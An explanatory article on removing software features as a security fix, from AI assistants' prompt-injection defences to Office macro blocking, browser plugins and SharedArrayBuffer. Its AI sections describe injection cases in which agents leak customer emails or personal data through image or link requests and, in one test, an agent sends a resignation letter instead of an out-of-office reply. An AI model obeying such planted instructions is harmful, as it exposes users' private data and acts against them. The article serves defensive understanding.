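# Removing features as a safety fix and what it costs AI products

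## What it means to remove a feature instead of repairing it

In software security, feature removal means ending or limiting a product's ability to do something dangerous, instead of repairing the flaw and keeping the ability. Makers of word processors and web browsers have done this for decades. Makers of AI assistants have done it since 2023, largely because nobody knows how to repair prompt injection, a weakness in language models.

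A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. A patch corrects a specific vulnerability and leaves the feature working as before. A redesign rebuilds the feature with tighter limits so that it can stay or return. A system's attack surface is every part that an attacker can reach and try to misuse, so each file format a program opens and each network connection it accepts adds to it.

A 2025 case shows how patching, redesigning and removing a feature differ. Salesforce sells customer-management software with a built-in AI agent. Researchers at Noma Security found that a stranger could plant instructions in a company's web contact form. When an employee later asked the agent about that contact, the agent followed the instructions and wrote other customers' email addresses into the web address of an image. Displaying the image sent the email addresses to the image's server. The developer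 Simon Willison explains in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that Salesforce kept a list of sites from which images could load, but one domain on the list had expired, so the researchers registered it. Salesforce patched the problem by correcting the list, then redesigned the feature by adding a mechanism that stops the agent from producing links to untrusted sites. Removing the feature would have meant that the agent showed no outside images at all. Redesign and removal can overlap, since a strict enough redesign also removes part of the feature.

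### Degrees of removal

The most severe form of removal is deleting the code. Browser makers did this to Adobe's Flash plugin around the start of 2021, and afterwards no setting in a current browser could restore it.

In a less drastic form of removal, the vendor switches the ability off for everyone but may keep the code. For example, web_fetch, a tool in Anthropic's assistant Claude, opens web pages and used to be able to follow links it found in them. The researcher Ayush Paul used such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Willison reports that Anthropic had withdrawn the ability by July 2026. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an ability has been switched off or deleted, but the difference matters to the vendor because an ability that was only switched off can be turned back on.

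A vendor can also turn a feature off by default and let users turn it back on. Microsoft did this in 2022, when it made Office block macros (small programs inside documents) in files from the internet. Or a vendor can keep the feature only for certain inputs or users. What remains of web_fetch works this way. It opens addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned, but not addresses the model composed itself.

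The mildest form of removal is a restricted mode, a setting that switches off risky features only for people who choose it or whose employer assigns it. OpenAI has two examples, Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT and the logged-out mode in its Atlas browser, where the AI agent works without the user's signed-in accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) recommends logged-out mode for any task that does not need a login.

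This ranking is based on how much the vendor removes, which only roughly matches how much protection users get. A default that most people keep may well protect more users than a stricter mode that few turn on.

### Why removal appeals to vendors

Removing a feature also closes flaws that nobody has found yet. In autumn 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Office, gained a preview pane that displayed web pages written by the model. Microsoft anticipated the danger from images and stripped image tags from these pages. Rehberger (2026), in *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, describes getting around this with a background image in a style sheet, and then with a font file, which a browser also fetches from an outside server. Either request could carry the contents of a user's email to an attacker. Blocking image tags closed only one of at least three routes. Removing the preview pane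 would have closed them all, including the font route, which presumably nobody at Microsoft had considered.

Removing a feature can also be faster than repairing it. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported the problem on October 16, 2025, and Microsoft marked it as fixed on March 5, 2026, 140 days later. Many online products contain switches that let the vendor turn off a feature from its own servers within hours, without customers installing anything. Engineers can use such a switch before they fully understand the bug, as long as they know which feature the attack uses.

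The reasoning is much older than today's AI products. In a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out several design principles, two of which bear on removal. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Economy of mechanism means that the design should be as simple and small as possible. They argued that ordinary use does not reveal unwanted ways into a system, because ordinary users do not look for them, so somebody has to inspect the design closely, which is possible only when it is small.

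Removing every feature that could be attacked would leave a computer that does nothing. Eric Lawrence, who works on security at Microsoft, makes this point in *Security: Tradeoffs* (2023) with a joke about a PC kept in a guarded vault and never switched on. He accepts that every feature adds attack surface, but thinks the question is whether a feature makes the whole environment safer or less safe. For example, an administrator might block WebUSB, which lets a website communicate with a device plugged into the computer. If employees then install the device maker's own program, the attack surface grows, because that program runs with far more access than a web page.

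Lawrence also describes a customer who followed Microsoft's advice to disable an old, insecure login method in the Edge browser. The customer had hundreds of older devices that accepted no other method, so it set Edge to open them in Internet Explorer mode, where the method still worked. This exposed the organization to attacks on Internet Explorer's aging code, without Edge's modern protections. Lawrence thought the customer would have been far safer ignoring the advice. Displacement usually refers to attackers switching to another route after one is closed, but removing a feature can also push users to an alternative that is sometimes less safe.

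### Prompt injection and the three conditions for data theft

Prompt injection is text placed in a web page, email or file that an AI system treats as instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes it as a kind of social engineering in which a third party misleads the model. Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden a line in their CV telling the assistant to approve them for interview. If the assistant complies, the applicant has taken control of a system they never had access to.

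Data exfiltration, the transfer of private data out of a system to an attacker, is a greater worry than a rigged job application. It requires an assistant that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that reads a user's email and can open web pages meets all three conditions. A stranger can send an email instructing the assistant to find a password in the inbox, add it to the end of a web address on the stranger's server, and open that address. When the assistant opens it, the server records the password in its log of incoming requests, even if it returns nothing.

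### Why prompt injection has no patch

Programmers have solved a similar problem before. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types part of a database command into a form, and a poorly written website pastes it into its own command, which the database then runs. The fix is the parameterized query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

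David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. The centre published the article in December 2025. A language model has no separate places for commands and data. The developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's email all arrive as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers can mark a passage as data, train the model to rank some instructions above others, or scan for suspicious text, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Filters for known attack phrases are the least effective, because an attacker can reword the same request endlessly. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection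 was, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

In December 2025 OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack, reported by outside researchers, that was written as a dull office email about restructuring paperwork and worked half the time in testing. The comparison with scams has some basis, because the email contains no odd string to flag and a filter has to detect deception as a person would, often with less context. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

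There is a serious case for repairing features instead of removing them, and it grew stronger during 2026. OpenAI trained a model to invent attacks and then trained its public models against them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked that the model had kept its ordinary abilities, because a model that does less is naturally harder to attack, which OpenAI does not consider useful robustness. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios.

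The attackers' success rate was zero only with two added safeguards; without them, it was 3.7%. One scans incoming content. The other blocks dangerous actions before the model can carry them out, which limits what the model can do rather than repairing it.

Later results support this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports no successful attacks in 110 browser scenarios with both safeguards on, but those attacks had been built against an older model. In coding tasks, Anthropic used a stronger automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 tries at each. Even with incoming content being scanned, it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, and real attackers rarely get 200 tries at a known target. Still, the two results suggest that a low attack success rate depends a good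 deal on who is attacking.

Low success rates also add up over many attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 0.05%, a thousand emailed copies of an attack would have about a 39% chance of working at least once. At 1%, a hundred copies would have a 63% chance. These figures are rough because real attempts are not independent. Willison says that in application security, "99% is a failing grade". When an earlier model had reached about 1%, Anthropic itself wrote that this was still a meaningful risk.

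### Why vendors cut the sending channel

If a model will sometimes obey a stranger, the remaining way to prevent data theft is to take away its access to private data, its exposure to outside content, or its ability to send data out. The first two are hard to give up because an office assistant is useful for reading private documents, and many of those, especially emails, come from outside. When researchers showed that a support ticket could make the coding tool Cursor leak secrets, its maker advised customers to connect only to trusted content. Willison thought this advice was hard to follow because hostile text can reach a model in so many ways. The ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove, and Rehberger calls it the only part of Copilot that anyone can realistically enforce limits on.

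Ordinary software can enforce the removal of a feature. A rule that web_fetch may not open an address composed by the model holds however persuasive the injected text is, because the model doesn't enforce the rule. The rule can have gaps, as Paul's chain of links showed, but such a gap is a specific flaw that engineers can find and close.

David C describes a stricter proposal, from a discussion between Willison and another developer, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. This would apply least privilege in full, but The Record noted that the proposal's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Vendors have mostly adopted weaker measures. In ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI's Safe Url check looks for information from the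 conversation in an outgoing request. If it finds any, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the request.

Removing a channel that attackers could use to steal data does not prevent other harms. In one demonstration, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the user asked the Atlas agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI also turned its attacking model on an AI-run vending machine in its office and got the price of an expensive item down to 50 cents. To defend against attacks like these, a vendor has to limit the actions an agent can take, much as a shop caps the refunds a clerk may give.

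### Removals made for other reasons

The removals described so far protect users from third parties, but vendors also withhold abilities to keep users from harming others. Anthropic released its September 2026 model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for the public, blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted people and organizations. Such blocks limit harmful output but don't reduce the attack surface. Their typical drawback is that they also stop harmless requests, which Anthropic concedes sometimes happens.

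The two purposes can even conflict. A measure against misuse apparently made one product easier to hijack. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, the filter sent about 64% of requests to the older model. With content scanning off, every successful injection came through the older model, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The filter had let those requests through, however, so they may have been easier to resist.

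Finally, vendors drop features because few people use them, they cost too much or something newer does the job, and these decisions can look like safety measures in hindsight. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT plugins with custom GPTs in the spring of 2024, after researchers had demonstrated prompt injection through plugins. Custom GPTs could still call outside services, so much of the exposure that had worried researchers remained. This suggests that security was not the main reason for the change.

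## Macros in Office documents

Microsoft's 2022 block on Office macros, unlike the end of ChatGPT plugins, was a security measure from the start, and several security companies recorded what attackers did before and after it. Macros are small programs inside documents. Most use Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), a programming language built into Office. Excel also has an older kind, Excel 4.0 macros, which consist of commands in spreadsheet cells and date from 1992, according to ThreatDown's *Microsoft is now disabling Excel 4.0 macros by default*. Companies use macros to automate repetitive work, such as copying a figure into every place where a report needs it.

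A macro can do almost anything an ordinary program can. Ducklin explains in *Office macro security* that the sender can set a macro to run as soon as the file opens, and that it can then replace items in Office's menus, launch other programs and connect to the network. Most people would hesitate to run a program that arrived by email, but a macro arrives inside what looks like an invoice or a spreadsheet. Graham Cluley recalls in *Microsoft rolls back plan to block macros by default* that the problem began with Concept, a virus that Microsoft distributed on a CD-ROM more than 25 years before it blocked macros by default.

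By early 2022 macros were a major way into company networks, though estimates of their share varied widely. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) cites the security company Expel, which found that macro-enabled Word documents and zipped JavaScript files together started 82% of the incidents it classed as "pre-ransomware". That figure overstates the share of macros because it includes the JavaScript files. According to The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks on change to block Office macros, despite security concerns*, Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security researcher, estimated that macros were the entry point for about a quarter of ransomware attacks.

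### Why warnings failed

Before the block, Office normally didn't run a downloaded document's macros until the reader clicked "Enable Content" on a security warning, and attackers designed their documents to get readers to click it. According to Sophos' *That didn't last! Microsoft turns off the Office security it just turned on*, attackers usually put instructions in the document showing which button to press, often with an arrow pointing at it, and gave a believable reason. A common pretext was that the reader could not view the document without enabling macros.

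The warning left the decision to the person the attacker was deceiving. Legitimate documents required the same click. One software firm, whose customers downloaded macro-enabled Word reports from its website, had told them to press "Enable Content". Someone who did that regularly for a supplier had little reason to refuse when a criminal asked for the same thing. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, said in TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* that users click through any warning. After a single click, Office treated the file as trusted and ran its macros every time it was opened.

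Microsoft had offered a stronger defense since March 2016, when Office 2016 gained a setting that let administrators block macros in files from the internet. Microsoft's *Office 2013 can now block macros to help prevent infection* (2016) announced the same setting for the older version, after customers had asked for it. The setting was off by default. As Ducklin notes, turning it on was hard for home users and small businesses, who had to edit Windows policies or the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings.

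Many organizations did turn it on, but enough people remained unprotected that macros stayed worthwhile for attackers. In 2021, the email security company Proofpoint observed almost 700 campaigns using VBA macros and nearly as many using Excel 4.0 macros, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A campaign here is a set of related malicious emails that Proofpoint's researchers have analyzed by hand.

### How the block works

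The 2022 block relies on the Mark of the Web, a hidden label that Windows attaches to browser downloads, email attachments and other files from outside. A number in the label gives the file's origin, with 1 for the organization's own network, 2 for a trusted site and 3 for the internet. Only disks that use NTFS, the standard Windows file system, can store the label, so a file saved to a USB stick in the older FAT32 format doesn't have one.

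Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* sets out what happens when someone opens a marked file that contains macros. For most file types in the subscription version of Office, the program checks in this order:

1. If the file is in a Trusted Location, a folder that the user or an administrator has designated as safe, the macros run.
2. If the macros have a digital signature from a publisher that the computer already trusts, they run.
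3. If an administrator has set a policy for such files, Office follows it.
4. If the user clicked "Enable Content" for this file before the change, the macros run.
5. Otherwise, Office blocks them.

Before 2022, the last step normally ended with the warning and its button. Now the user sees a "Security Risk" message whose only button, "Learn More", leads to an explanation of the danger. Microsoft's *A potentially dangerous macro has been blocked* advises people to delete a file if they are unsure what its macros do.

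To run the macros anyway, users can tick "Unblock" in the file's Properties window, which removes the mark, and then reopen the file. This takes only a few more clicks than before, but an attacker now has to talk the victim through steps outside the document. A company with many macro users can instead sign its macros, keep the files in a Trusted Location, or add its file server to Windows' list of trusted sites. Files synchronized to a computer by OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage service, have no mark, so their macros are not blocked.

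These exceptions also create risks. If a user trusts a publisher, Office will run every macro signed with the same certificate, and the trust applies throughout Windows. Adding a website to the trusted list gives it extra permissions outside Office. Anyone who can save files to a Trusted Location can put a malicious macro there. Microsoft therefore tells administrators to use these locations sparingly and to control who can write to them.

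### The rollback and return

Microsoft announced the block on February 7, 2022, and began rolling it out to preview users on April 12. On June 6 it reached the Current Channel, the main update stream for people who get new features as soon as they are ready.

The block disappeared a month later. Vince Hardwick, a British Office user, was trying to demonstrate the new message for a video when he noticed that the old one was back. He asked about it on Microsoft's blog on July 6, and No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022) quotes a Microsoft manager's reply: "Based on feedback received, a rollback has started." Microsoft confirmed several days later that the rollback was temporary, and on July 20 it announced that the block would return.

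Much of the public criticism came from small businesses that distributed macros to customers. On June 30 the owner of the software firm with the Word reports described three employees' attempts to register their own company as a trusted publisher (akountourides, 2022, *The issue with blocking internet macros by default in Office!*). Each had a different experience, none of which matched Microsoft's instructions, and one problem took hours to solve after Microsoft's support staff had failed. Signing all its macros had not helped the firm much, because each customer still had to add it as a trusted publisher. The owner suggested keeping the one-click button for signed macros, or having Microsoft maintain a list of approved publishers.

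Another commenter, quoted by The Stack, thought the change suited companies with large technical teams but would badly disrupt small and medium-sized ones. Ducklin says it also affected organizations that shared files through cloud services such as SharePoint and OneDrive. They thought of those servers as internal, but Windows treated them as part of the internet unless someone had configured it otherwise.

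Microsoft never said which complaints had led it to pause the block. It had promised "additional changes to enhance usability", but when the block returned, the only changes it named were to its documentation, which now explained more clearly what to do with files on SharePoint or a network share. This suggests that much of the trouble came from Microsoft preparing its customers poorly, although better instructions did not remove the extra work. In a comment under the same announcement, a business that produced Excel reports later complained that clients contacted it about the block every day. Another customer found that attachments from colleagues received the mark on some computers but not on others.

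The rollback also hurt people who had done what Microsoft asked. Hardwick's company had rushed to buy a certificate and sign its macros before Microsoft withdrew the block without notice. Security specialists objected too. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the rollback "a terrible idea" and said she had lost count of the campaigns she had seen that used macros against civil society groups.

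### What Proofpoint counted

In late July 2022, Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* compared campaigns in October 2021 and June 2022. Those using either kind of macro fell by about 66%. The number using VBA macros fell from just under 70 to just over 21, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite*. Over the same period, campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%, from about 70 to nearly 200.

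A container is a file that holds other files, such as a compressed archive (ZIP or RAR) or a copy of a whole disk (ISO) that Windows can open like a drive. Shortcuts (LNK files) normally open a program or document, but attackers can make them run commands. Proofpoint's count of shortcut campaigns rose by 1,675%, but from a small starting number. A rise from 4 campaigns to 71 would produce the same percentage.

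Containers worked because Windows marked the downloaded container but often not the document extracted from it. Without the mark, Office did not treat the document as coming from the internet, so it offered the old "Enable Content" button. The Office check also did not cover shortcuts or ordinary programs, so attackers could put one of those in the container instead of a macro document.

Whether the mark survived depended on the software. Matt Wixey, a researcher at the security company Sophos, tested this with a Word document and reports in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images as macro usage dwindles?* that the mark vanished when he extracted the document from an XZ archive. With a ZIP file, the mark survived extraction through the normal Windows menu but not through a command-line tool. The popular program 7-Zip had only just gained an option to pass the mark on, which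 was off by default.

Campaigns using containers and shortcuts rose by about 130, while those using VBA macros fell by nearly 50. This does not prove that attacks increased overall, because the categories may overlap (a container can hold a macro document) and the VBA figures leave out Excel 4.0 macros. But there is no sign in these figures that attackers sent less malware in total. Campaign counts also do not measure how many people each campaign infected.

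### Whether the block caused the fall

Proofpoint's 2023 follow-up, *Crime Finds a Way*, attributes the change in attackers' behavior largely to Microsoft. The timing complicates this explanation, since Microsoft introduced two restrictions and each took many months to reach all users.

| Update channel | Excel 4.0 macros off by default | VBA macros from the internet blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Current Channel | October 2021 | June 6, 2022; withdrawn in early July; resumed July 27 |
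| Monthly Enterprise | December 2021 | October 11, 2022 |
| Semi-Annual Enterprise (Preview) | March 2022 | October 11, 2022 |
| Semi-Annual Enterprise | July 2022 | January 10, 2023 |

Proofpoint's comparison ended in June 2022. By then the VBA block had been in the Current Channel for less than four weeks, and none of the enterprise channels had it. The block itself therefore cannot have caused most of the fall.

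Attackers were apparently reacting to the announcements. Sherrod DeGrippo, then Proofpoint's head of threat research, told Computer Weekly that they began looking for ways around the block as soon as Microsoft announced it, and that the July rollback had no notable effect on them. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft appears to reverse VBA macro-blocking* reports that by the end of April 2022, when only preview users had the block, the group behind the Emotet malware was testing links to OneDrive files in place of macro attachments. However, the announcements can explain only changes after February 7, and Proofpoint's comparison starts four months earlier.

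The Excel 4.0 restriction could account for part of the 66%, because that figure combines both kinds of macro and Microsoft began disabling Excel 4.0 macros by default just as the comparison started. The restriction is a weaker explanation for the fall in VBA campaigns, since VBA still worked. If anything, losing Excel 4.0 macros should have pushed some attackers toward VBA. The restriction may still have persuaded attackers that macros in general had no future.

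Comparing two single months can also mislead, especially when one large group can change the totals. Emotet's operators, for example, probably caused a jump in Excel 4.0 campaigns in March 2022. But October 2021 was a reasonable starting point. There were almost 700 VBA campaigns in 2021, or about 58 a month, and a fall from 58 to 21 is still 64%.

Proofpoint sells email security and counts what its analysts choose to examine, so evidence from other companies matters. Microsoft declined to comment on the figures when The Record asked for its article *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*. Sophos saw detections of common Office file types fall between April and September 2022 while those of disk images rose. Wixey found it "hard to say" whether archives were making up the difference, since detections of the most common archive formats had barely moved for most of that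 time. Trend Micro's *Email Threat Landscape Report* also attributes a decline in malware detections in 2022 to the block.

IBM's X-Force security team, which measured the volume of emails rather than the number of campaigns, has the best evidence that the change lasted. Spam carrying documents with malicious VBA macros fell by 93% from 2022 to 2023, and almost none appeared after late March 2023, by which time the block had reached all the main update channels. Microsoft's two restrictions very probably caused most of the decline. The 2022 figures mainly reflect attackers preparing for a block they expected, and the following year's data show that they did not return once it was in place.

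### Where attackers went next

Containers helped attackers only temporarily. In November 2022 Microsoft fixed part of the problem that had made ISO files attractive, and prominent criminal groups used them much less afterwards, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros*. By 2023, ISO files made up only 3% of the containers that IBM saw delivering malware. IBM instead attributes the decline to email filters, which could treat disk images as suspicious because ordinary emails rarely contain them. Both explanations may be right.

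Some attackers moved to HTML smuggling, in which the victim opens an attached web page and the browser assembles a malicious file from code hidden in the page. The technique grew sharply between June and October 2022 and returned in February 2023, but IBM measured a 96% fall for 2023 as a whole, which it attributed to better detection on users' computers.

Early in 2023, several criminal groups tried attacking through OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, whose documents can contain other files. Microsoft blocked embedded files with dangerous extensions that April, and IBM saw very little of this method after March. Microsoft acted within a few months of criminals adopting the method on a large scale, whereas it had taken more than 25 years to block macros from the internet by default.

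Groups that had once relied on a single method began changing methods constantly. One group, which Proofpoint calls TA570, had used macros almost exclusively, but after the block it tried as many as six different attack sequences in a month. Longer sequences can give defenders more chances to stop an attack. In an August 2022 case that Wixey describes, the victim had to follow a link in an email, download a disk image and open a shortcut, which ran a script that loaded the malware. Security software could have interrupted any of these steps. Attackers can also benefit from extra steps, which let them check whether the target is a real victim or a researcher's test machine.

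Attackers also returned to an old flaw in Equation Editor, an Office tool for writing formulas. Microsoft patched it in November 2017, but in 2023 IBM found that malicious email documents exploited it more than any other flaw. They were relying on organizations that had not installed the patch after more than five years.

By the end of 2023, where IBM's figures stop, attackers had replaced macros mainly with links in emails and PDF attachments containing links. IBM expected both to remain common in 2024. They are harder to remove than macros or disk images because blocking them all would disrupt a company's legitimate email. TA577, a group that mostly used malicious links and PDFs after the spring of 2023, infected victims with Qakbot, a program that gives criminals access to a computer. IBM notes that such infections have led to ransomware attacks.

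## Browser plugins and old web formats

Browser makers have less freedom to change features than Microsoft, which could decide on its own how Office treats macros. Other people own the websites that rely on a browser feature, and many of them never hear that it is being removed. If a site stops working in one browser, its visitors may blame the browser and switch to another. Browser makers have therefore developed a slow procedure for removing features, and Google carries out most of it in public for Chrome.

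### How browser makers retire a feature

A web feature is anything a browser offers page authors, such as a JavaScript function or support for a file format. Before removing one, Chrome's engineers estimate the damage from the share of page loads that use it. *Web Feature Deprecation* (Mirian, Bhagat and colleagues, 2019) describes the rule of thumb at the time, that engineers could generally remove a feature used in fewer than 0.03% of page loads. *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Freed, 2025) gives the newer, stricter limit as 0.001%, or one page load in 100,000.

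An engineer then proposes the removal on a public mailing list, where senior developers approve or reject it. If they approve it, Chrome starts showing warnings in the tools web developers use, and Google turns the feature off in test versions of the browser to see what breaks. Next, Google turns the feature off for everyone, with temporary exemptions. A website can register for a trial that switches it back on for that site, and a company can set a policy that keeps it on for its own computers. When the exemptions expire, the engineers delete the code. Chrome for Developers' *Feature deprecation and removal in Chrome* adds that Google doesn't usually remove a feature that other browsers plan to keep.

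Usage counts are only a rough guide to how much damage removing a feature will do. They can be too high because many sites check whether a feature exists and would still work without it. The WebKit project, which makes the engine inside Apple's Safari, tells its developers that only an actual removal shows what will go wrong. The counts can also be too low. Chrome collects them from people who have usage statistics turned on, which Mirian and colleagues describe as the default for consumer installations, so software that companies use internally may be underrepresented. The counts also don't measure how much safer a removal makes people, which Peter Snyder and colleagues tried to assess in 2017 for 74 web standards.

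Warnings to developers don't always work either. Application Cache, which let websites work offline, had a serious weakness on unencrypted pages. An attacker on a public network could plant a fake copy of a site, and the browser would keep showing it after the user left that network. Firefox declared the whole feature obsolete in September 2015. Van Goethem and Joosen's *Towards Improving the Deprecation Process of Web Features through Progressive Web Security* found that its use on encrypted pages still began to rise in early 2018 and fell sharply only when Chrome turned it off by default.

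Many features get a warning but are never removed. In February 2022, Van Goethem and Joosen counted 1,245 officially obsolete web features and found that Chrome still supported 1,093 of them. They think browser makers are reluctant to be the first to remove a feature because users may move to a browser where the old sites still work. They propose that all browsers remove dangerous features on the same dates.

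Mirian and colleagues classified 117 Chrome deprecations from a two-and-a-half-year period and found that security was the reason for only 25. They then used Chrome's past removals to estimate how widely used a feature could be and still be removed. On Windows, the limit was 0.04% of page loads for security removals and 0.13% for removals meant to make the web less confusing for developers, so Chrome was apparently no more willing to break sites when a feature was dangerous.

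### Plugins and Flash

NPAPI, a plugin interface from the Netscape browser of the 1990s, let a browser load an outside program to handle content the browser did not support, such as video or 3D games. These plugins were compiled programs installed on the user's computer, unlike the later ChatGPT plugins, which connected the assistant to online services. An NPAPI plugin generally had all the permissions of the person using the browser, so a web page that exploited a flaw in the plugin could take over the computer.

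Google could not repair the plugins because they belonged to other companies, such as Microsoft and Oracle, and users often failed to install updates. In September 2013, Google announced that Chrome would phase out the whole interface the plugins used, which it blamed for crashes and security incidents. It also published the share of Chrome users who had launched each of the most popular plugins in the previous month, and updated the figures a year later.

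| Plugin | September 2013 | October 2014 | Web standard that could do the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silverlight (video streaming) | 15% | 11% | HTML5 video with Encrypted Media Extensions |
| Unity (games) | 9.1% | 1.9% | WebGL |
| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% | WebGL |
| Java | 8.9% | 3.7% | No single replacement |
| Google Talk (calls) | 8.7% | 7% | WebRTC |
| Facebook Video (calls) | 6.0% | 3.0% | WebRTC |

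These figures are shares of monthly users, so they are not comparable with the page-load limits, but millions of people used these features. Google could remove them because most had a replacement built into the browser: Encrypted Media Extensions for copy-protected films, WebGL for 3D graphics, and WebRTC for voice and video calls. Removal was also easier because a handful of companies made the popular plugins, and Google itself made two of them.

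In January 2014 Chrome began blocking NPAPI plugins by default, with a temporary allow-list for the most popular ones. Java was not on the list because Chrome already blocked it for security reasons. The allow-list ended in January 2015. Chrome 42 turned off NPAPI support by default that April, but users and companies could turn it back on until Chrome 45 removed that option in September.

Adobe's Flash, which played animations, games and video, survived this because Chrome ran it through a newer interface that kept it in a sandbox, a restricted environment with little access to the rest of the computer. This redesign might have saved Flash, but researchers and criminals kept finding flaws in it, and websites were dropping it. According to Google, 80% of desktop Chrome users visited a page with Flash every day in 2014, and only 17% did by July 2017. That month Adobe announced, together with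 the main browser makers, that it would end Flash at the close of 2020. It said that HTML5, WebGL and WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run compiled programs safely, could now do most of what Flash did. Chrome turned Flash off by default in 2019 and removed it in January 2021. Adobe had also built a cutoff into the player that blocked Flash content from January 12, 2021.

As plugins declined, attackers moved to other targets, as they later did after the macro block. Recorded Future, a security company, ranks the flaws that criminals use most. Flash accounted for eight of the top ten in 2015, when Chrome was removing NPAPI. In 2017, seven of the ten were in Microsoft products, including Office. The 2017 ranking also covered phishing emails, which partly explains the change, but attackers probably found Office more rewarding once browsers had started blocking Flash.

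Some organizations were not ready even after three years' notice. South Africa's tax authority still had forms in Flash, and in January 2021 it released its own browser so that people could fill them in. Volunteers preserved many old games and animations by writing Ruffle, which plays Flash files inside an ordinary web page. The Internet Archive began using it in November 2020. Ruffle runs under the same restrictions as any other code on a page, so people can use this content without the plugin that had made it dangerous.

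### SharedArrayBuffer

Browser makers took years to remove Flash but disabled SharedArrayBuffer within days. A web page can run several pieces of JavaScript at once in separate threads, which normally have to send each other copies of their data. SharedArrayBuffer, which browsers introduced in 2017, lets the threads share a block of memory, so demanding programs such as games and video editors run faster.

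On January 3, 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in the design of most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and carries them out in advance. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. An attacker can exploit this in three steps:

1. The attacker's code gets the processor to read secret data during a wrong guess.
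2. The processor then uses the secret to choose which location in ordinary memory to load into the cache.
3. The code times how long it takes to read each possible location. The fast one is in the cache, which gives away the secret.

A malicious web page could use this method to read passwords or other data from any site that shared its process (the running program and its memory).

The timing step requires a very precise clock, because the difference between a fast and a slow read is usually less than a ten-millionth of a second. Browser makers reduced the precision of the clocks available to web pages, but a page could build its own clock with SharedArrayBuffer. One thread adds 1 to a shared number as fast as it can, and another thread checks the number before and after each read.

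SharedArrayBuffer worked as designed, and the flaw was in processors that the browser makers did not produce. Because the feature had no bug to patch, Firefox, Chrome, Edge and Safari disabled it in early January, without the usual warnings and exemptions. This was easier than removing Flash because the feature was only months old and few sites depended on it.

Chrome restored SharedArrayBuffer on desktop computers in 2018, after engineers had changed how the browser keeps sites apart. Chrome's Site Isolation runs each website in a separate process, and by July 2018 Google had turned it on for nearly all desktop users. A page could still use Spectre to read memory in its own process, but other sites' data was mostly in other processes. Google estimated that the extra processes increased Chrome's memory use by 10–13%.

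Site Isolation did not fully separate data from different sites, because a page can load images and other files from other sites into its own process. The browser makers eventually agreed on a stricter arrangement called cross-origin isolation. To qualify, a site has to send two headers, which are short instructions that accompany a page. The Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy header cuts the page's connections to windows from other sites, so that the browser can put the page in its own process. The Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy header makes the browser refuse files from other sites unless their owners have agreed to let the page load them. The process then contains only data that its owners have agreed to have there, and the browser makes SharedArrayBuffer available.

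Firefox restored the feature on these terms in July 2020, Chrome for Android in January 2021 and Safari in December 2021. Desktop Chrome, which had looser conditions, adopted the same requirement in July 2021. The requirement is a burden for some sites because advertisements and sign-in windows from other companies can stop working on an isolated page. Google extended its temporary exemption for desktop sites more than once.

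Older features can also make it harder to isolate web pages from each other. The setting document.domain let pages on related addresses, such as two subdomains of the same site, read each other's data. Van Goethem and Joosen report that more than 10% of page visits set it, but only 0.3% to 0.5% used the access. A browser could not predict whether a page would use it, so it had to keep related pages in one process. Browser makers therefore had to phase out the setting before they could isolate pages more strictly, and Microsoft scheduled the change for version 119 of Edge.

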